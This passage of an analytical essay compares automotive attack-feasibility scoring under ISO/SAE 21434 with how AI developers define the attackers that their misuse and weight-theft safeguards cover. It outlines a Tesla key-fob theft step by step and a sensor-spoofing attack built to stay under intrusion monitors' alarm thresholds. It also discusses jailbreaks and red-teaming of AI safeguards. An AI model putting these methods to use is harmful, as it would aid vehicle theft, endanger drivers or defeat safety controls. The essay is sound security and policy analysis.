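### Scoring the theft of a Tesla

In *Systematic Risk Characterisation of Hardware Threats to Automotive Systems*, Pickford, Attale and colleagues applied the method to ten attacks that other researchers had demonstrated, including one in which a thief copies the key fob of a Tesla Model X.

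The thief needs a second fob and a modified body control module, the computer that handles the car's locks. The thief reads the vehicle identification number through the windscreen and gets within Bluetooth range of the owner. The modified module uses the number to wake the owner's fob and then sends it a malicious software update, which the fob installs because it cannot check whether the software is legitimate. The update lets the fob send out the unlocking code, which the thief's equipment then requests. Once inside the car, the thief connects to the diagnostic port, pairs the second fob and can drive away.

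| Factor | Level | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Less than a week | 0 | The attack is already public |
| Expertise | Proficient | 3 | Building the device takes skill, using it takes much less |
| Knowledge | Restricted | 3 | The builder has to know the fob well |
| Window of opportunity | Easy | 1 | Owners regularly park in public places |
| Equipment | Bespoke | 7 | Parts are hard to get, but manufacturer channels supply them |
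| Total | | 14 | Medium feasibility |

Pickford and colleagues used a time scale that gives no points for anything under a week. The final Annex G gives one point for more than a day, so the total could be 15, which is also rated medium.

The theft's financial and privacy impacts were rated major, because the owner loses the car and perhaps the personal data in it, and its safety and operational impacts were rated moderate. The overall impact is the highest of these ratings, major. According to *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), the standard's example risk matrix assigns a risk value of 3 to a major impact with medium feasibility. The value would be 1 if the theft had very low feasibility and 4 if it had high feasibility.

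The matrix also gives a 3 to a moderate impact with high feasibility and to a severe impact with low feasibility. A nuisance that is easy to cause, a car theft and a killing that takes great effort can therefore all have the same number in a summary. A reader who wants to know which attackers a manufacturer considered has to check the five factors.

### Risks to reduce and risks to keep

If the manufacturer decides to reduce the risk, it must then write down a cybersecurity goal, which is a requirement to protect an asset against a threat scenario. For the key fob, the goal might be that only the manufacturer can install software on it.

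A manufacturer that shares a risk with someone else, or retains it because of an assumption made in the analysis, must write a cybersecurity claim. ISO and SAE define this as a "statement about a risk" and add that it can include the justification for sharing or retaining the risk. A cybersecurity claim is much narrower than a safety claim because it concerns one risk that the manufacturer has not removed.

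The Tesla fob can illustrate both. The researchers who found the weakness proposed that the fob check a digital signature before it accepts an update. Pickford and colleagues consider this a partial fix because the check relies on SHA-1, an old method of computing a short fingerprint of a file. An attacker who crafted a malicious update with the same fingerprint as a genuine one could still get past it. They recommend a further check that detects such forgeries. A manufacturer could instead retain the remaining risk, assuming that car thieves will not make the effort to forge an update. It would then have to state that assumption in a cybersecurity claim, where an assessor could question it.

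Engineers later have to verify that the claim is consistent with the treatment decision, and confirm that it is valid when they validate the finished item in the vehicle. A note in the standard makes the reasons for keeping or sharing a risk subject to monitoring, so a new attack can lead the company to reconsider.

A cybersecurity claim is the closest thing in the automotive standards to a written exclusion of an attacker. It concerns a particular risk and gives a reason that can turn out to be wrong. ISO 21448 instead excludes feature abuse for every manufacturer, and nobody has to explain why the exclusion is acceptable for a particular car. A language model developer that decides not to defend against a state intelligence service, for example, could write that exclusion in the same form as a cybersecurity claim.

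The text is slightly inconsistent about when a claim is necessary. Clause 9 requires one for risks that a company retains because of assumptions, but under a note in clause 15, the reasons for retaining any risk go into a claim. The wider reading is safer when stating which attackers are covered, since almost every decision to leave out an attacker rests on an assumption about what that attacker wants or has the resources to do.

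A more serious weakness is that the standard sets no limit on the risk a company may retain. In *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*, Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci point out that two companies making the same kind of item can find the same risk and treat it differently. One could reduce a risk of 4 while the other retains it with a written justification. They recommend guidelines with thresholds for each part of the vehicle, such as the chassis or the powertrain. Until such thresholds exist, a cybersecurity claim shows what a company has excluded, but not whether the exclusion is reasonable.

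### Targeted attack feasibility

A feasibility rating describes a design as it is, so a customer needs a target to tell a supplier how strong a component should become. ISO and SAE have been drafting one in a supplementary document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475. Lightman's *Overview of PAS 8475* describes targeted attack feasibility (TAF) as the rating expected of an item or component after engineers have applied cybersecurity controls.

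Lightman, who co-chairs the project group, gives the example of a customer developing an item in which a secure gateway protects component A. The customer hires a supplier to make the component and specifies "TAF 1" for its communication pathway, which means the supplier's controls must reduce the feasibility of a given attack path to medium. The customer does not have to reveal the item's architecture, and the supplier can choose the controls.

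On the points scale, TAF 1 means the attack path must be hard enough to score at least 14 points. This is a compact way to state the strongest attacker a component must resist. A manufacturer whose component had no gateway in front of it would presumably require more, perhaps a rating of low, which starts at 20 points.

Both companies have to use the same scoring method for this to work, because "medium" can mean something quite different under the other methods the standard allows. They also have to agree on where the attacker starts. If the supplier counts the effort of getting past a gateway it has never seen, and the customer counts that effort again, the finished car will be easier to attack than either of them believes.

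TAF concerns how strong the controls are. The draft also develops cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs), which concern how thoroughly engineers must work to justify confidence in those controls. Annex E of ISO/SAE 21434 already has four CALs, and its example derives them from the impact and how remotely the attacker can operate. Lightman's slides reduce them to three, called basic, intermediate and advanced. *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025) explains that each cybersecurity goal gets a level, the requirements below it inherit that level, and engineers develop each component to the highest level among its requirements.

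The levels can determine who may check the work. Wooderson (2025), in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, proposes no mandatory assessment at level 1. At level 2 the assessor must not report to the same direct superior as the people who did the work, and at level 3 the assessor must be independent of their department in management, resources and authority over release. For AI, too, it is sensible to state the strength of attacker a design must resist separately from the assurance that it does so. A developer might aim to stop expert attackers but have only its own staff test the defences, or aim to stop only amateurs but have outsiders test the defences thoroughly.

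The draft is behind schedule. The working group started in November 2022, and in December 2025 Wooderson expected publication in the first quarter of 2026. DIN's *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards institute, lists the document as a draft dated July 2026, and in October 2026 Breier and Hou described it as "under publication". Anyone who writes TAF into a contract in December 2026 should check whether the final text is out and whether its definitions match the draft. TAF will probably not be binding under the document itself, because the drafters put it in an informative annex, which contains guidance but no requirements.

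### Components built for an unknown car

Unlike the supplier in Lightman's example, who has a customer, a chip maker often designs a processor years before it knows which cars will contain it. ISO and SAE call such a component "out-of-context" and give the example of a processing unit, with assumed cybersecurity requirements, for use in different items.

The chip maker has to guess the conditions its chip will operate in. It might assume that the car maker will lock the debugging port after production and that only authenticated messages will reach the chip. It then designs the chip to be secure under those conditions. If a car maker leaves the port open, the chip maker's analysis no longer covers the car, even though the chip is the same. The car maker therefore needs the chip maker's list of assumptions along with the chip.

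ISO/SAE 21434 treats conditions outside an item similarly. Engineers record them as requirements on the operational environment, other people fulfil them, and the final vehicle-level validation must confirm that they are valid.

A laboratory that sells access to a language model is in the chip maker's position. It may assume that its customers verify their users' ages or limit how many questions each person can ask, but the furniture shop with its sofa assistant may do neither. If the laboratory's attacker scope depends on these measures, the laboratory should list them, and the shop cannot repeat the laboratory's safety claim until it has put them in place.

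### Attack potential in the Common Criteria

The five factors come from the Common Criteria, an older system for evaluating the security of IT products. ISO/IEC 15408 sets out its criteria, and ISO/IEC 18045 gives the method evaluators use to apply them. Both have new editions from May 2026. ISO (2026) lists a fifth edition of Part 3 of ISO/IEC 15408, which covers assurance, and the fourth edition of ISO/IEC 18045 replaces the 2022 edition.

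Common Criteria evaluators describe the attacker, whereas ISO/SAE 21434 describes how easy the attack is, so "high" has opposite meanings in the two systems. An attack that requires high attack potential is hard, and only a capable attacker can carry it out, while an attack with high feasibility is easy. The table compares the two using point ranges from Abouelnaga and Jakobs, which predate the 2026 editions.

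| Points | Attack potential required | Feasibility in ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | High |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | High |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Medium |
| 20–24 | High | Low |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | Very low |

ISO/SAE 21434 merges the two weakest classes of attacker into one rating, which loses some detail in the range where most real attackers probably fall. In the Common Criteria's terms, a component that meets TAF 1 resists attackers of enhanced-basic potential on the path in question, but attackers of moderate potential can defeat it.

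The same attack can get different totals and land in different rows under EVITA and ISO/SAE 21434, because the EVITA version of the scale gives 10 points for an attack that takes up to six months and ISO/SAE 21434 gives 17. ISO (2026) lists the main changes to ISO/IEC 18045 as terminology, the evaluators' tasks and alignment with ISO/IEC 15408. The list does not include new point values, but an evaluator should take the current ones from the standard's annex on vulnerability assessment.

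An evaluation under the Common Criteria includes one of five grades of vulnerability analysis, and the higher grades test the product against stronger attackers. A smartcard's buyer can read from its certificate how strong an attacker the evaluators assumed. According to Wooderson, the usual complaints about such evaluations are that they are slow and expensive, are hard to extend to the great variety of car components, and require the maker to disclose its designs. But accredited laboratories produce comparable results that other countries recognize. The slowness would be a bigger problem for language model developers, since they may release a new model before an evaluator has finished with the old one.

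### Three methods that give different answers

Apart from adding up points, ISO/SAE 21434 allows two simpler ways to rate feasibility. One uses only the attack vector, meaning how close the attacker has to get. An attack over a network rates high, one from an adjacent network medium, one that needs local access low, and one that needs physical access very low. The other uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scheme for software flaws. It multiplies four numbers, for the attack vector (V), the complexity of the attack (C), the privileges required (P) and the involvement of a user (U):

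E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

Breier and Hou show that neither method can distinguish one physical attack from another. In CVSS, V is 0.20 for physical access. Even if the other three numbers take their highest values, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, E is only 0.91, and any E up to 1.05 rates very low. A car with an open debugging port therefore gets the same rating as a car with its keys stored in a certified security chip.

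The points method has no such ceiling, but its results depend heavily on assumptions. Breier and Hou scored four hardware attack steps from the literature under different assumptions about who the attacker was and whether anyone had published the method. One step was disturbing a chip with an electromagnetic pulse while it checks its software. The rating changed for three of the four steps, and the electromagnetic attack received all four possible ratings, from very low to high. Assuming a major impact, its risk value ranged from 1 to 4.

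Breier and Hou chose the levels themselves, so their study shows how much the ratings can change but does not measure how much working teams disagree. Powley and colleagues, cited by Costantino and colleagues, had earlier compared the three methods and also concluded that they are neither equivalent nor interchangeable.

The Tesla theft shows how this could affect a real assessment. Its points give it a medium feasibility rating. The attack-vector method also gives medium if the rater bases the rating on the Bluetooth connection, which requires the thief to be nearby. But the thief also has to plug into a port inside the car, and a rater who treats that as the main obstacle would rate the feasibility very low. The risk value would then fall from 3 to 1, even though researchers have already demonstrated the theft.

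According to a note in the standard, the choice of method can depend on the stage of development and the information available. The standard recommends the attack-vector method for early stages, when engineers do not yet know the specific attack paths. This is reasonable as long as somebody repeats the rating later with a better method. But a reader who sees only the word "low" in a safety claim still cannot tell which method produced it.

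Breier and Hou propose a stricter rule for hardware. Engineers rate an attack step as if the component had no special resistance to it, and change the rating only when they have the required evidence. Depending on how much the step matters, that evidence may be a written argument, documents from the supplier or a test. This rule would suit language models well. A developer who believes a new filter will stop experts would have to rate the model without the filter until someone has tested the filter against experts.

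### Different raters and the state of knowledge

Two people using the same method can also disagree. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting assess companies against ISO/SAE 21434. In *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, they expect scores to vary between experts and note that a numerical system cannot remove this uncertainty. Breier and Hou cite criticism from within the industry that the points method gives inconsistent results which often do not match reality. The critics say that analysts understand one factor in particular, the window of opportunity, in very different ways.

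The Tesla score is at the bottom of the medium range. The equipment was rated "bespoke", but "specialized" isn't obviously wrong either, since thieves can buy the parts. That rating would lower the total to 11, making the feasibility high and the risk value 4.

Companies may also use their own scales if they map them onto the standard's ratings, which is another reason ratings can vary. Costantino and colleagues score a network attack that disables the sensor meant to stop a car window from crushing someone's hand. They give each of five factors 1 to 4 points, for a total of 12, which is low feasibility on their scale. Annex G's example points for the same levels add up to 31, which is very low feasibility.

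Some disagreement comes from who the attacker is. For physical attacks, Breier and Hou distinguish five profiles:

- the owner, who has the car for as long as they like and can buy spare parts
- the workshop, which has it for hours or days, with tools
- the thief or other unauthorized person, who has minutes or hours
- the analyst, who buys an identical unit and takes it apart in a laboratory
- the remote attacker, who can run software in the car but cannot touch it

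The same attack step gets 0 points for window of opportunity if the car's owner does it and 10 if a thief has to remove a unit and put it back unnoticed. That difference can change the rating even though the car is the same. Naming the attacker profile lets others check the score. An AI developer could likewise state whether the attacker is a paying customer, an employee or someone with a stolen account.

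Publishing an attack has a similar effect. The first person to attack a chip may need months to learn how it behaves, while a follower needs only the published procedure and the same tools. Smartcard evaluators therefore rate the effort of discovering an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. ISO/SAE 21434 does not make this distinction, which matters in the Tesla case because the device is much harder to build than to use. If somebody sold it ready-made, a buyer would need neither skill nor inside knowledge, and the total would fall from 14 points to 8 even with the equipment still rated as bespoke. Universal jailbreaks are also harder to invent than to copy, so a single score for "using a jailbreak" would leave out either its inventor or the people who copy it.

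Research can also make an attack easier without anyone publishing a ready-made tool. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, November 2026) describes a simulated attack on a lane-keeping system. The attacker intercepts the sensor's measurements of the car's position in its lane and sends slightly wrong positions to the steering computer. Earlier attacks of this kind required confidential data about the vehicle and its monitoring system. In this one, the attacker records ordinary traffic on the car's network, fits a statistical model to it and keeps the false values within the normal range of error.

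The simulated car drifted 1.25 metres sideways, past the 0.9-metre half-width of its lane, and stayed outside for 9.21 seconds. Each intrusion monitor raised an alarm at most 2.4 per cent of the time during the attack, compared with 66 to 100 per cent for conventional attacks. The new method scored 13 points lower than the version with inside knowledge, which raised its feasibility rating from low to high. The car was a light vehicle travelling at about 20 kilometres an hour, so the physical result may not carry over to a motorway. The change in score matters more here, because a manufacturer that relied on the secrecy of its design would have wrongly excluded this attacker.

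The study also found that the standard's risk calculation gave the stealthy attack and four conventional ones the same maximum risk value, even though the monitors easily caught the conventional ones. Ud din and Ahmed propose a version of the risk value that accounts for detection. AI developers who rely on monitoring and account bans would need something similar, since those safeguards work partly by catching people before they succeed.

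### When time substitutes for skill

Adding the factors assumes that an attacker who lacks one thing can make up for it with another. For example, an attack that takes a layman six months with ordinary tools and public information scores 17. An attack that takes a team of experts one day with several items of bespoke equipment also scores 17 (8 for the experts and 9 for the equipment). Both have medium feasibility, but few attackers suited to one would be suited to the other. More time would not give the layman a team's expertise, and the experts may have no interest in a task that takes six months.

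As long as the five levels stay attached to the attack path, a score describes the combination that path requires and doesn't imply that the two attackers could swap places. But if someone reports only the total, or sets a target such as TAF 1 that refers only to the total, a component could meet its target because it is tedious to attack, and fail as soon as somebody automates the tedious part.

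HEAVENS, another automotive risk model, leaves out elapsed time because its designers do not regard it as a primary factor. Röttgermann and colleagues agree, but to make HEAVENS scores comparable with those of ISO/SAE 21434, they set the points for time at half the sum of the other four factors. An attack that needs rare skills and special tools then counts as slow, and a layman's patience cannot raise the score by itself. However, an attack that needs little skill and a great deal of time, such as trying thousands of small variations of a question on a chatbot, counts as quick.

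Breier and Hou report that Schröder and Breier went further in their work on machine-learning models in automated driving, measuring the attacker's effort with separate indicators and concluding that no single value could express it. For a safety claim about a language model, the simplest remedy is to give all five levels for each attack path along with the total, so that a reader can see whether the safeguards stop unskilled people, impatient people or both.

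## How AI developers state which attackers their claims cover

AI developers usually name a kind of attacker, such as a novice or a state, and argue that the model would not give this attacker dangerous help. They seldom rate an attack path factor by factor. Some definitions of the attacker include training or budget, but few include how long the attacker will keep trying.

### Users and thieves

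A developer has two separate claims to make about attackers. One is that its safeguards stop users from getting harmful help through the product. The other is that its security stops thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's monitors or account bans and retrain it until it no longer refuses harmful requests.

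A claim that a model resists jailbreaks and a claim that its weights are secure need different evidence because they cover different attackers. A patient customer looking for a jailbreak needs only an ordinary account and no hacking skill, while a criminal gang that breaks into the developer's network need not know any jailbreaks. A thousand hours of jailbreak testing therefore gives no reason to think the weights are secure.

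Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks from the company's models. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, a developer should argue at each weapons threshold that neither using the product nor stealing the weights will make certain attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

### The attackers Anthropic names

The least capable attackers in the policy are individuals or groups with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. A model reaches the first weapons threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help such people make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. The developer should then argue that individuals and relatively small teams cannot easily get this help, and should take precautions against opportunistic theft of the model's weights.

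The second threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons and assumes the attacker is a well-resourced team. A footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses CB-2 if it can replace the world-leading specialist such a team would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of perhaps a few hundred people. A further threshold, for models that automate AI research, adds malicious employees, up to and including the chief executive, and teams backed by the most powerful states.

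The policy assumes stronger attackers for more capable models, which is reasonable because those models are worth more effort to misuse. But for each threshold it lists both Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry, and the strongest attackers appear mainly in the recommendations. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. At CB-2, the company itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to a wider range of uses. Quoting the recommendation as Anthropic's attacker scope would therefore overstate what the company has promised.

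System cards, the reports published with new models, apply the thresholds to a particular product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only people and organisations Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos, which has looser safeguards. The company treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities and considers the remaining catastrophic risk from known weapons "low, but still not negligible". It judges, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of CB-2. Anthropic kept the same division for the models it released in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

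The system card also gives a reason to doubt that these kinds of attacker will stay distinct, because expertise may matter less than the definitions assume. In one exercise, five teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had only general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Expertise still mattered in Anthropic's weapons tests, where people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors forward.

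Some attackers also fall between the thresholds. In the system card for an earlier model, Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CB-2 but could, without safeguards, "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic expected a smaller model, Sonnet 5, to give limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but was uncertain how much it might speed up people who already have expertise. Neither threshold describes a trained scientist who could do much of the work unaided and wants to do it faster. Such users exist. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support weapons development.

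Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for offensive hacking. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that hacking is not one of the policy's four threat models and has no formal rating, even though it drove more of the changes in that risk report than anything else. Anthropic does have safeguards against hacking, which it tests, and it also acts against other malicious use. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted in seven areas, including surveillance and fraud. But without a threshold for hacking, the policy does not specify any kind of hacker that the safeguards must stop.

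### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes an attacker much like the one at CB-1. Its "High" level for biological and chemical risk covers models that help novices, defined as people with a basic relevant technical background, create known threats. The "Critical" level includes models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

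Google DeepMind instead defines attackers by their resources. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns actors with low to medium resources. Resources differ from skill, so a wealthy amateur meets OpenAI's definition but may not meet Google DeepMind's, while a virologist with no money may meet only Google DeepMind's. Two companies could therefore both claim to have protected their models against "low-skilled misuse" after testing them against different people. All three companies revise these documents, so a safety claim that borrows a definition should also give the document's version.

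### RAND's levels for thieves

The most detailed scale for attackers who try to steal model weights comes from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. Its five levels, called "operational capacity" (OC), rate the operation rather than the organisation behind it, because an intelligence service may spend years on one target and an afternoon on another.

| Level | Type of operation | Roughly comparable effort | Budget up to |
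|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person for several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One person for several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals for several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people for a year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people for several years | $1 billion |

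Each attacker level (OC) has a matching security level (SL). A developer at SL3 can probably stop most OC3 operations but should expect a determined state to succeed. The scale avoids the main weakness of the car industry's points total because each level specifies people, time and money together, so one can't be traded for another.

Developers cite RAND's security levels as shorthand for the attackers they have in mind. Google DeepMind's framework recommends security in line with SL2 for its weapons threshold, which covers a lone professional but not a criminal syndicate. Anthropic's recommendations for CB-2 and for automated research call for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Under those recommendations, the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies within such a regime would not have to treat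 each other as threats to their weights, so whether a claim covers a rival laboratory could depend on what that laboratory had signed.

SL4 does not cover the top-priority operations of the most capable states. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's policy, the company cites RAND's view that robust protection against state-level attackers is "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. Any developer that claims to resist every attacker should therefore explain how it achieves that protection.

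Anthropic's clearest written exclusion concerns insiders. Since May 2025, the security standard for its ASL-3 protections, the set it applies at CB-1, has excluded both "sophisticated insiders" and employees whom a state has compromised. The earlier version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic gives two reasons in the changelog, both relating to weapons. The first is that the threat requires many people to have an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. The second is that few employees could steal the model, so they do not change the risk much.

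This has nearly the same form as a cybersecurity claim under ISO/SAE 21434 and is just as open to question. A single employee who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model at once, so many people could end up using the model even if few are able to steal it.

### People who get fewer safeguards

Developers deliberately give some people a less restricted model, and these people are neither the public nor thieves. Plans that Anthropic published in 2024 base such access on the partner's overall trustworthiness and the benefit of the intended use. These checks have to happen outside the conversation. The September system card reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than another recent model, Opus 5. A poisoner who poses as a safety inspector might therefore have more success with Mythos 5.1.

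A claim to cover certain attackers can fail even when the safeguards on the public product work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of these vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", according to the report.

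The least capable attackers in Anthropic's policy could have avoided the safeguards by taking a job. The gap is not evidence that any of them did, but a claim about "users" during those eleven months would have been misleading unless it specified which users had the safeguards switched on.

### A worked safety case for malicious use

None of these frameworks shows how a developer can estimate the risk from a named attacker. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) does so for a hypothetical assistant offered through an online service. The assistant is capable enough to be dangerous without safeguards, and the developer wants to show that, with them, it adds less than a set amount of expected harm, T.

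The attacker is a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. The argument has four steps.

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask along one route to harm.
2. A red team, which consists of people paid to get past the safeguards, tries to obtain answers to these requests. The developer records how many requests each member fulfils and how long it takes. A separate team measures how much time an account ban costs an attacker, and the developer adds this to the first team's times.
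3. An "uplift model" converts the extra time into risk.
4. The developer keeps testing after release and improves the safeguards, or restricts access, before the estimate exceeds T.

For this to work, the red team has to be at least as dangerous as the novices. Clymer and colleagues want its members to be better at evading safeguards than the average novice and to have at least the same information and resources, including a budget to buy jailbreaks on black markets. They should earn bonuses for success and own no shares in the developer, because a shareholder might want the model released.

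The uplift model multiplies the expected number of attempts a year (a), the damage from a successful attempt (D) and the average chance of success. If f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to spend and p(t) is the chance of success after time t, then the risk is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Experts estimate p(t) for a world without the assistant and for one with an unguarded assistant. Safeguards leave the steps of the attempt unchanged but make each take longer. If a novice would normally make Q requests a day and needs extra time E(r) to get r of them past the safeguards, the progress that once took r/Q days now takes r/Q + E(r). The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. (The printed formula for the world with no assistant contains the unguarded assistant's success curve, evidently by mistake.)

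The paper leaves the values to the developer, so the following figures are invented. Suppose there are ten attempts a year, a successful attempt kills 1,000 people on average, and safeguards triple the time everything takes.

| How long the novice persists | Share of attempts | Chance of success with no assistant | With an unguarded assistant | With a safeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
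| 1 month | 60% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 5% | 1.5% |
| **Expected deaths a year** | | **13** | **86** | **18** |

A novice who persists for three months against the safeguards makes only as much progress as they would in one month without them. The assistant adds 73 expected deaths a year without safeguards and five with them. If T is ten, the developer can release the safeguarded version.

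The result depends heavily on which attackers the table includes. Suppose one well-funded team also makes one attempt a year, and the assistant raises its chance of success from 2 to 5 per cent despite the safeguards. That adds 30 expected deaths, six times as many as all the novices add together, and puts the total far above T.

Clymer and colleagues exclude such teams with one claim near the top of their argument, that the assistant can push risk above the threshold only by helping novices along the chosen route. They support it with expert judgement of the model's capabilities. The claim may have been plausible for the models of early 2025. A developer that believes its model without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers, as Anthropic believes of Mythos 5, could not make the claim without adding a second branch of the argument to cover those attackers.

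The safety case covers theft just as briefly. It assumes that the safeguards will stay in place, partly because no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. Someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards, so the calculation depends on a security claim that somebody else has to support.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and admit that some are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution. The weakest assumption may be that attempts are independent of each other. A jailbreak posted on a forum helps every novice who reads it, so many attempts can become easier at once. To address this, they simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, risk takes three months to rise above the threshold because novices need time to use what they learn,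 so a developer that promises to respond within one month would be in time.

That simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak does not prompt more people to try, and that the harm happens slowly. The man who wants one frightening letter to a former partner would finish before any monthly review begins. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is hard to make when a few requests can do serious damage, and they leave fast threats as an open problem.

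### Guidance from Britain and the EU

The safety case follows a five-step procedure that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published in February 2025. As Clymer and colleagues apply it, the developer first writes a safeguard requirement, which describes the threat actor and the harmful scenario in detail. The developer then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence about them before and after release, and argues that they are sufficient.

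The institute's guidance does not impose a standard attacker. Its most useful feature here is that developers name the attacker before testing, so they cannot choose one after seeing the results that the safeguards happen to stop. This works only if the developer dates the requirement and keeps later changes visible.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet certain duties under the EU AI Act. Signatories have to set a security goal that specifies which threat actors their security against theft is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, so they cannot leave insiders out without comment. For malicious use, safeguards should withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking, and testers should draw out a model's abilities as effectively as realistic attackers could. Developers decide for themselves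 what budget and patience to assume those attackers have. Anthropic handles the code in a separate compliance framework, so its scaling policy may not contain its full attacker scope.

### What the definitions leave unstated

The table compares these definitions with the five factors that car makers use to score an attack.

| Definition | Time | Expertise | Knowledge of the system | Access | Equipment or money |
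|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Unstated | Basic technical background | Unstated | Product or stolen weights | Unstated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Unstated | Support from recent PhDs | Unstated | Product, or stolen or modified weights | Millions of dollars |
| OpenAI, "High" | Unstated | Basic relevant background | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| Google DeepMind, weapons threshold | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Low to medium resources |
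| Clymer and colleagues | Over two weeks, then a spread of durations | Little or none in the field | No more than the red team has | Accounts, until banned | Under $30,000 |
| RAND, OC1 to OC5 | Days to years | One capable person to 1,000 specialists | Unstated | Whether the attacker starts with access or infrastructure | $1,000 to $1 billion |
| UK guidance | For the developer to specify | For the developer to specify | For the developer to specify | For the developer to specify | For the developer to specify |
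| EU code | For the developer to specify | For the developer to specify | For the developer to specify | Insiders and outsiders, for theft | For the developer to specify |

None of the three companies' definitions of malicious users specifies how long an attacker spends on an attack. At CB-1, an undergraduate who tries for a weekend counts as the same attacker as one who tries for a year, although the car industry's scale would put them at least 18 points apart.

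Developers state what the attacker knows about the system even less often. For a language model, this knowledge would include how the classifiers work, which topics they flag, and which jailbreaks others have already found.

"Expertise" also means different things in the two fields. The automotive scale rates skill at attacking the product, whereas the AI companies' definitions mostly rate skill at using what the attacker gets from the model. A person may have either skill without the other. For example, a teenager who is very good at jailbreaks may be unable to grow a culture, so the word "novice" alone doesn't make clear which skill an attacker lacks. Clymer and colleagues come closest to covering both, since their novice has little knowledge of the field and their red team sets an upper limit on the average novice's skill at evading safeguards.

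### Who decides which attackers to leave out

A developer that decides which attackers its claims cover could exclude those it cannot stop, and Anthropic's record gives this concern some support. Anthropic widened its exclusion of insiders in May 2025, the same month it first released a model under the ASL-3 protections. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has gone through nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic gave up that unconditional commitment in February 2026, on the grounds that less careful competitors would take the lead. A developer can therefore change both which attackers it promises to stop and what it promises to do if its protections are inadequate.

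Publishing an exclusion at least lets others challenge it. If Anthropic hadn't explained why it left insiders out, critics couldn't have objected that one insider could leak the weights to everyone. If RAND is right about states, honest developers also have to exclude some attackers. A rule that punished developers for admitting exclusions would encourage vaguer claims.

This reply is convincing for exclusions that come with reasons. It is weaker for attackers whom nobody mentions, such as the hacker without a threshold, because a critic has to notice a gap before challenging it. It also depends on someone outside the company being able to examine the evidence. Outsiders could not have learned from the public policy that contractors had unfiltered access, and learned of it when Anthropic reported it.

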